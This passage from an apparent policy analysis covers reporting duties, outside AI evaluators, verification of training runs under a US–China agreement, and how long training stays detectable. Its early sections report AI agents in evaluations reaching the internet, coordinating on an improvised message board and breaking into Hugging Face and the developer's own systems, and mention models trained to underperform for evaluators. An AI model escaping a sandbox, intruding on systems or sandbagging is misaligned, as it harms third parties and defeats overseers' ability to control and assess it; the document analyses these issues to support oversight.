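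Choosing tasks more carefully may help too. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. AISI reports that faulty instructions sometimes led agents to believe their task had no permitted solution. Evaluators could remove or correct such tasks, although they may need some very hard ones to find out what a model can do.

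The total number of accidents might still rise for a while. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and some of their developers will be less careful. But these accidents would mostly expose careless developers, since a government that wanted to hide a program could disconnect the computers before starting.

### Reporting duties and outside evaluators

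Without a dependable signal, outsiders have to rely on what developers report or let them examine. A willing developer can report quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. If OpenAI had stayed silent, nothing outside the company would have revealed the result.

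Some reporting is now compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the law's categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so some of the break-ins in the table probably would not have counted.

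A reporting duty can cover only what the developer knows. Anthropic discovered a break-in in July, so it could not have reported it in April. At OpenAI, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. A law could require developers to search their transcripts regularly, which would leave fewer incidents unnoticed.

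Dishonest reporting is a harder problem because if a developer leaves an evaluation out of its report, other countries have nothing like seismic data to reveal the omission. A reporting law gives employees a clear violation to expose, and it may deter companies that fear fines or lawsuits. It does much less to reassure a foreign rival, which would have to trust another government to enforce the law against its own companies and perhaps its own military.

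Outside evaluators can judge a model better than readers of a report can, because they can run the tests themselves. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment, and as a trusted partner it can switch off the filters that normally block misuse. Private companies do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, although most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Other governments can compare such results with a developer's own claims.

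But most of this access is voluntary. In October 2025, Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* described Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not clarify what that means in practice. Evaluators often get limited access to the model, little technical information and too little time.

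The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much the terms of an outside review matter. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, and they published 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period included the break-in but not the agents' first access to the internet in May or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Anthropic was discussing a broader review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

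Evaluators also depend on the developer to give them the right model. Testing the two versions of Mythos Preview could have led to quite different conclusions, even though nobody was trying to mislead AISI. A developer that wanted to hide a capability could supply a weaker version or train the model to fail certain tasks. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, but no method can reveal the abilities of a model that the developer withholds.

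Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. Irregular provided the environments for the evaluations that led to Anthropic's three incidents, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. AISI later had its own incident. Each additional organization that tests dangerous capabilities will need sandboxes as secure as the developer's.

Permission matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A government can repeat the test on its own computers instead of trying to observe it, which makes such testing a form of national technical means. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got about as far on The Last Ones as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such testing can begin only once the weights are public, so it would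 not have revealed the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

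## How an agreement could monitor training runs

A foreign government can find a large data center from outside, but it cannot reliably measure the training runs inside. It could learn much more under an agreement that required developers to declare their runs and let somebody check the declarations. In August 2026, Daley outlined such an agreement between the United States and China.

Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing, and would ban any run of that size that was undeclared or unmonitored. Both countries could keep building more capable models. In return for declaring its own runs, each government would get early warning of the other's, which could spare it an expensive emergency response to a surprise.

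Daley presents the agreement as a test case rather than a plan. A real one would also need the cooperation of other countries that host AI chips or rent out computing. Daley's agreement also assumes that both governments value warning more than secrecy. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, even with better monitoring.

### What each side would declare

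National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records of how they used their chips. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe such declarations in more detail. Owners would declare their large clusters, and users would declare how they used them. A list of clusters is fairly easy to share, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A full account of a training run is much more sensitive because it could include the model's weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues would have a secured computer examine this material and report little more than whether the run complied.

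The secretariat would then have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
4. Does anyone have a large cluster that they have not declared?

A violator will choose the kind of violation that monitors are least likely to detect. If monitors have a 99 percent chance of catching a hidden run in a declared data center but only a 50 percent chance of finding a secret data center, a sensible cheater will build a secret one. The chance of detection is then 50 percent, however good the instruments in the declared data centers are.

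To answer the third question, the secretariat would compare the computation a site could have done with the amount its operator can account for. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a declared site has 100,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier power calculations, the site can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the operator can account for 80 percent of this, 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is missing, too little for a forbidden run. If the operator can account for only 60 percent, 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is missing, which is enough for one. The secretariat would also have to add up the missing computation across sites, since a developer might spread one run over several.

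Honest operators will also have gaps between declared and actual computation. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could give the same explanation for hidden work, so the secretariat would need a good independent estimate of how much recalculation a given run requires.

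### When the records do not match

If the secretariat found a suspicious gap, it would request managed access, a visit in which the host shows inspectors what they need to see and shields the rest. Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome responses. Monitors could ask for an explanation, investigate, monitor part of the site more intrusively, demand that the operator pause the cluster, or impose partial penalties. Daley suggests more inspections, or suspending the violator's access to the other country's market. He wants the two governments to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. They could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

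Monitoring would have to be fast. If a site like Colossus 2 can complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, a letter with a 30-day deadline would be too slow. Daley therefore wants records to reach the secretariat during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging them.

It may also be unclear whether a government approved a company's violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, which they should normally notice before a foreign monitor does. Failing to report a large run would then be evidence against them. This inference seems reasonable for an enormous run in a known data center, but a government could miss a smaller one.

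### The tools

Most of the simpler tools are familiar from nuclear inspections. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2024 proposals by Wasil and his co-authors included inspectors, a chip register and whistleblower protection, but not instruments attached to the chips or the re-running of declared work. Later proposals added both because an inspector who looks at a rack of chips cannot tell what they are calculating.

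A chip register would list the owner and location of every AI chip, and owners would update it at each sale or move. Satellite analysts can only estimate how many chips a building holds, but inspectors with a register could visit and check the identity of a random sample. Cameras and guarded gates would then help show that nobody had moved chips in or out between visits. New chips would be easier to register than older ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Registering the millions of older chips would take declarations and investigation.

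Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work. To cover all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from data, of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A checker can use them later to confirm that nobody has substituted other data. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, but somebody still has to judge from this raw evidence whether the work was correct and allowed.

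Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between chips, which is cruder but needs no access to the data. Inspectors would make sure that chips could communicate quickly only within small groups of perhaps 128.

Tamper-evident logs are records that an operator cannot secretly change. One common method is to include in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must then alter every later one, and a monitor who has kept a recent code will notice. But this method cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. Chips could help by signing each entry with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could forge the signature. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this general kind. If the flaws were in the hardware, the owners might have to replace the chips, and Baker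 and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

A checker can catch false entries in a training record by re-running parts of the training. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Suppose a record has 1,000 stretches and 50 are false. A checker who re-runs 60 at random, 6 percent of the original work, has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch. With only 10 false stretches, the chance falls to 46 percent. These figures assume that a false stretch always fails the test, but researchers have found ways to fake training records that pass simple versions of it. Even a perfect match would not rule out a separate run on other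 chips.

Employees can reveal what is missing from the records. Technical papers name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with monitors, who might offer them rewards or asylum for reporting violations. If employees lied, interviews could also expose contradictions between their accounts. But a government planning to cheat could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so nobody knows how well this would work.

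The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each tool would take to develop.

| Tool | What it adds to the outside view | Development time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Inspections of data centers | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Detailed training logs | What the operator says each run did | Under 1 year |
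| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects missing from the records | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored fences and gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Whether somebody has interfered with them | 1 to 5 years |
| Re-running parts of a computation | Whether a declared run really happened | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | A trusted record of the chip's work, or a limit on it | 2 to 5 years |

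These estimates date from 2024, and the tools are two years closer only if people have been building them since then. In 2024 one fund granted $4.1 million for research on secure processors of the kind in the last row, and another funder expected to give $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. These sums are very small compared with the cost of the data centers the hardware would monitor.

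Governments that wanted an agreement immediately would have to rely on monitoring methods that require inspectors on site. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about this because access can make up for immature technology. If there is no secure way to test what a chip is doing, an inspector can read the code instead. This works technically, but the host would have to show a foreign inspector the secrets it most wants to protect.

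### Limits too low to see from outside

Daley doesn't specify the size of the limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, have proposed specific numbers for a much stricter agreement. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes banning all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

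Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high could lead to human extinction. They note that two capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The ban would therefore stop developers from training new models even at this scale, but existing models could stay in use.

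The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book arguing for such a halt, has a draft treaty article that uses the same two limits. It adds a third, of 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Before a run in the middle range, a government would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could begin if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend this deadline. The agency could also request checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It would not share what it learned with other governments unless it found a violation.

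Outside observation would help very little at these limits. About 290 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they would use far too little power for satellites to find them reliably. A cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes. It could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years for 10²⁴. If an owner could link 18 of these clusters without slowing them down, they would finish the larger run in about 100 days, even though each cluster was small enough to escape monitoring.

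A lower limit also leaves much less room for error in the accounting. At the site with 100,000 H100s, an operator could leave more than a quarter of the work unexplained under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than 0.3 percent under a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months, and warn that small violations could fall within the error margins of external sensors. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first.

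Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips fails before monitoring known ones does. They also find that existing proposals give less attention to hidden chips. If monitors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. But the roughly one million chips they expect to remain untraced could carry out more than 3,000 forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same time. Inspections of declared buildings would not find those chips, so enforcing such a low limit would depend on informers, suppliers' records and the right to search suspicious sites at short notice.

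### Access that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a government needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the government could exploit in a war. Daley applies this argument to AI. The problem is worst when satellites and other national technical means are not enough, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

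To determine the size of a training run, a monitor might ask about an AI data center's chips, their connections, their workload and the training itself. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings serve its military or intelligence agencies. Theft of the model is an even bigger problem, because a spy who gets the weights has the model itself, whereas a nuclear inspector can see a warhead without being able to take it.

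Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, so a foreign government can observe them without entering a factory. In biotechnology, the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. Partly for this reason, the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent system of inspections. Daley notes that ordinary disputes over trade and biodefense also contributed.

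A large data center is as hard to hide as a missile silo, but like a fermenter it has both benign and dangerous uses. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a treaty would be hard to verify partly because benign AI is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI. A limit on computing partly avoids this problem because monitors need to measure only the size of a training run, not its purpose. MIRI's proposal loses some of that advantage because it would also restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check such restrictions and lists privacy concerns among their drawbacks.

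### Ways to reveal less

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been able to measure one fact and little else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used radiation detectors that could distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they emitted, with minimal disruption to the host's work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this example and argues that AI has no comparable measurement that could reveal harmful behavior in advance. The number of operations in a training run is more promising to measure, because it is a physical quantity that can be measured without interpreting the model.

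Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else it records. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information they see would not be enough.

Baker and colleagues suggest a physical arrangement that would partly achieve this. The monitors would supply and guard a small computer cluster, so that they could trust its results. The host would put its data into the cluster, control the room around it, and limit what information could leave, perhaps to a yes or no. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related technology in a pilot with Anthropic, running safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. Both organizations took part willingly, so the pilot provides little evidence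 of how well the technology would withstand a hostile government.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if monitors ask enough questions. If monitors may ask whether a site's total computing was above any figure they choose, ten questions that each halve the remaining range could narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. Daley wants tests of what leaks through repeated questions, and through combining the answers with other information such as satellite images or job advertisements. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he does not regard this as proof that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a foreign state.

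Improvements in data analysis could make the conflict worse. A regular series of compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments or how often its chips break down. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored reports using the tools available ten years later. If it shares less, more doubt remains about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, much as the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections in 1963. Daley hopes to slow this cycle by having experts from both countries test the equipment together before governments fix their positions. They would work in a body like the Group of Scientific Experts, but in short rounds instead of over two decades.

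Governments could reduce the conflict more simply by keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They could also set a high limit on training compute. If no run lasted longer than 100 days, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let each country keep up to about 29,000 H100s closed to inspectors, because those chips could not exceed the limit in that time. A limit of 10²⁴ would allow only 290. MIRI's researchers accept that verification might leak sensitive information, but think preventing superintelligence justifies that risk. A government that doubts their forecast of extinction will probably disagree.

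Baker was more hopeful in his 2023 study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". Preparation is important because most of the tools that best protect secrets still need years of development. An agreement signed now would have to use the most intrusive methods, before either country had much experience of trusting the other with them.

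### Whether the same tools would work on a cyber range

Some of these tools would work on a cyber range if its owner declared it. Ranges already keep detailed logs, and the owner could make them tamper-evident. Inspectors could check that the range had no connection to the internet. They might also re-run an exercise from the logs, but they would need the attack program, which the owner would not want to show them. A secured computer that reported only yes or no might protect the program, if the two governments could agree on what it should check. A rule against rehearsing attacks on copies of hospital networks, for example, would be hard to apply because hospitals' defenders practice on the same copies.

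Finding undeclared ranges would be much harder. Baker and colleagues chose to count AI chips rather than track electricity, code or data, because electricity has too many other uses and code and data take up too little space to find. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips that come from a few factories. A cyber range can run on ordinary servers, and no register could usefully track every server. A government could open its official range to inspectors and test its weapons in another building. Probably only an employee, a spy or an accidental leak would expose those tests.

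## How long AI training would stay detectable

How long AI training stays detectable depends on which training run monitors are looking for. The most advanced runs should stay visible as long as developers keep making them bigger. But a government may worry about one particular capability, such as skill at breaking into power grids. Developers need less computing for the same capability every year, so a run that produces that capability will eventually be too small to detect.

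### The largest runs

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the most demanding models grows about fivefold a year, and says that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much computing as in early 2026, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size on H100 chips would draw about 120 gigawatts, around a quarter of the average electricity use of the United States. Better chips would need less power, but the growth will probably slow before 2030.

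These runs would stay detectable for years even if their growth slowed. The smallest site that analysts can reliably find in satellite images draws about 10 megawatts, while a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP draws about 200 megawatts on H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that AI chips improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If computing per watt improved at that rate and developers never went beyond 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of that size would still need more than 10 megawatts for another 11 years.

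The largest training run may also stop producing the most advanced model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in the computing power used for training, and suggests that better data is the most likely reason. If that continues, monitors could watch the largest runs and still miss the most advanced model.

### A formula for a fixed capability

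Let C be the computing that a given capability needs today, D the smallest run that monitors can detect, and g the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. After t years, the same capability needs only C/gᵗ. Monitors lose sight of the run when this figure falls to D, which happens after

t = ln(C/D) / ln(g) years.

For example, if C = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and D = 10²⁴ FLOP, C is 500 times D, and the natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2. If efficiency triples every year, g is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so the run stays detectable for about 5.7 years.

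Published estimates of g vary a lot. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others estimated a factor of about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarizes the 2024 study and gives its own estimates of 16 and 60.

The result also depends on the choice of D. Setting D at 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, assumes that monitors have chip records and inspections, because a run of that size is too small to find in satellite images. The last column of the table instead uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a 10-megawatt site can perform in 100 days.

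| g | Source | What the estimate covers | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The 2024 study, as summarized by MIRI | The main phase of training, 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without those copied from stronger ones | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | Catching up with levels that others had already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
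| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | The same data | 1.5 | 0.7 |

These results are illustrations, not forecasts, because the estimates of g measure different things and nobody knows how much computing a particular dangerous capability needs. The formula also assumes that g and D stay constant. If chips did 1.3 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before, a detection threshold in megawatts would correspond to a larger run every year. For g = 3, this would shorten the 5.7 years to about 4.6.

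### Why the efficiency estimates differ

Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models to see how much capability extra computing adds. The models in each family share methods and data but differ in how much computing was used to train them. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to greater efficiency.

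How long the training run would stay detectable depends heavily on the family used to estimate efficiency gains. The first two families imply that efficiency multiplies by 5 and 4 each year, while the third implies 20. The researchers do not know why the third is so different. Their full range runs from 1 to 50. At 1, efficiency would not improve, so the run would always stay detectable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training computing than any before them, and draws a line through them over time. The yearly gains ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000×, so the overall figure depends on how they are averaged. One of the steepest lines starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less computing, but training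 efficiency had not improved that much in a week.

A critic argued in the comments that the result depended on Grok 3 and one inefficient Llama model. When MIRI's researcher removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method was unreliable but made a fairly similar forecast. MIRI's researcher expected the computing needed to match one recent Chinese model to fall about 20-fold in the following year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

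Epoch AI reviews the available estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, the example run would still need more than 10²⁴ FLOP for 2.7 years, and the interval gives a range of 1.6 to 9 years. The speed of catching up matters more to monitors than progress at the frontier, because a second developer can repeat what the first has shown to be possible. That is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously, even though they are the noisiest.

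The gains may also be smaller for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If this pattern holds, g would fall as the run needed for a fixed capability shrinks, and the run would stay detectable for longer than the formula suggests. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the smaller threshold in the table.

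On the other hand, g could rise if AI systems take over much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations overall, in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out possible shortages of chips for experiments and training, which might stop the acceleration. Still, a limit on large training runs might not prevent such a loop, since existing models would be doing the research.

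### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also split one training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centers and communities that combine their chips over the internet.

Training runs spread across linked data centers are the easier case for monitors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still draw more than 800 megawatts on average, about as much as San Diego. Monitors could find the sites easily but would have to add up the computing done at all of them. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

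Spreading a training run across many more sites used to be impractical because, in ordinary training, the chips exchange large amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let each group of chips work for longer between exchanges and compress the data it sends. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for a model with 5 billion weights trained in two data centers, with one second of calculation per step. To keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, the ordinary method needs a connection of 183 gigabits per second, while the new method needs 3, or 0.75 with stronger compression.

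Training runs over the internet are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the largest at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest ordinary runs. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* described a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by contributors who could join or leave freely. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper calls it the largest collaborative run of its kind to date, although the top of Epoch AI's range is slightly higher. The run used about a thousandth of the compute of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, but almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI would allow.

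Distributed training is slower. In INTELLECT-1, a run for a model with 10 billion weights, the computers spent 7 minutes exchanging results after every 38 minutes or so of work, so they lost about 16 percent of their time. The model also learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. A rough extrapolation suggests that a run on 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as an ordinary one.

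Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered chips, because separate computers can attempt tasks without exchanging results at every step. More than 800 separate groups of chips contributed attempts to a later run called INTELLECT-2.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in the largest runs overall has recently grown 5-fold a year. But Epoch AI doubts that distributed runs will catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers will struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

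A distributed run can cause problems for monitors even if it is smaller than the largest runs. If distributed runs stopped growing at 5 × 10²³ FLOP but efficiency improved sixfold each year, then in just under four years they could reach a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, leaving aside the lost effectiveness. The existing projects recruit contributors openly, so their runs are not secret. A developer who wanted secrecy would have to obtain the chips quietly and keep everyone who handled them from talking.

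### Computing at the time of use

Developers can also get better results from a model after training by letting it work for longer on each answer, as "reasoning" models do. Daley argues that this extra computing can add new abilities without a new training run, so training compute is a useful warning sign for now but not a permanent measure of capability.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how computing can move from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much computing to train as Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier. It also did better on tests, but it wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run. Some of the measured gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting work to when the model is used, which a limit on training does not cover.

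*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that this may matter less if dangerous tasks need a lot of computing, because only large clusters could supply it and an agreement would already cover them. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. That would rent one H100 for 12 hours at $2 an hour, and nobody outside would notice. The critic in the comments replied that such costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can do. Even these tasks may not stay expensive, since the analysis also cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given test score falls by 5 to 10 times a year.

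### Copies of stronger models and open weights

A developer can train a model with much less computing by using the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training computing. At that ratio, copying a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a site of about 6 megawatts could complete in 100 days. DistilBERT was very small by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for larger models. But in principle, monitors could miss the training of a copy even if they had detected the training of the original.

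Distillation probably explains part of the gap between the estimates of 6 and 60, because Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and MIRI included them. It may not explain much, since Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a developer used distillation.

Another commenter on MIRI's analysis was somewhat reassured because, if cheap copies need an expensive original, stopping new large training runs would also deprive copiers of stronger models to learn from. A company can also restrict access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Neither measure prevents people from copying models whose weights are already public.

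Someone who can download a model's weights does not need a large training run. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A small amount of further training may also be enough to add dangerous skills. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He thinks the same of training one, even if the developer keeps it private, because other states might be unable to verify that every copy had been deleted. Monitoring would then have to cover the use of models as well as their training, including on very small clusters.

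### What could keep training detectable for longer

The concentrated supply of chips is probably the most durable advantage monitors have. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so rival factories are unlikely to spread quickly. He thinks new chips would be much easier to track than those already sold. Better algorithms let a developer do more with each chip, but they do not increase the supply of unregistered chips.

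Governments could also lower the threshold as efficiency improved. A tenfold reduction in D adds ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, and less than 7 months if it is 60. Each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and laboratories under inspection, so the next one would be harder to agree on.

Limits on algorithm research would address the problem more directly by reducing g, the yearly gain. If they cut g from 10 to 1.5, a run that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still need more than 10²⁴ FLOP for about 15 years instead of 2.7. A ban on large runs might itself slow research, because some improvements seem to help mainly at large scale. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

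Enforcing such limits would be difficult. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if many of these researchers disappeared into a secret program. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Interviews with researchers would also become much less useful if AI systems did most of the research.

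Tighter rules on clusters could make hidden distributed training more expensive. MIRI's draft agreement originally let people keep unregistered clusters with the computing power of up to 16 H100s, but did not limit the clusters' memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates the effect of also limiting each cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forced the developer to use five times as many clusters. The developer would need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret.

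The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and a wealthy government might accept double the cost. The need for many people to keep the secret seems a better safeguard, but fewer people would be needed as training became more efficient. If a run needed 10,000 clusters today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut that to about 1,700 after one year and fewer than 300 after two.

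### Opposite trends in nuclear and AI monitoring

Nuclear monitoring has become easier over time because the signal stays the same while the instruments improve. A well-coupled one-kiloton explosion in the rock at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 4.45 today, as it would have in the 1960s. Scientists can now learn more about weapons without exploding them, but a one-kiloton explosion still releases a kiloton of energy. Decoupling can weaken the seismic waves, but only by a limited amount.

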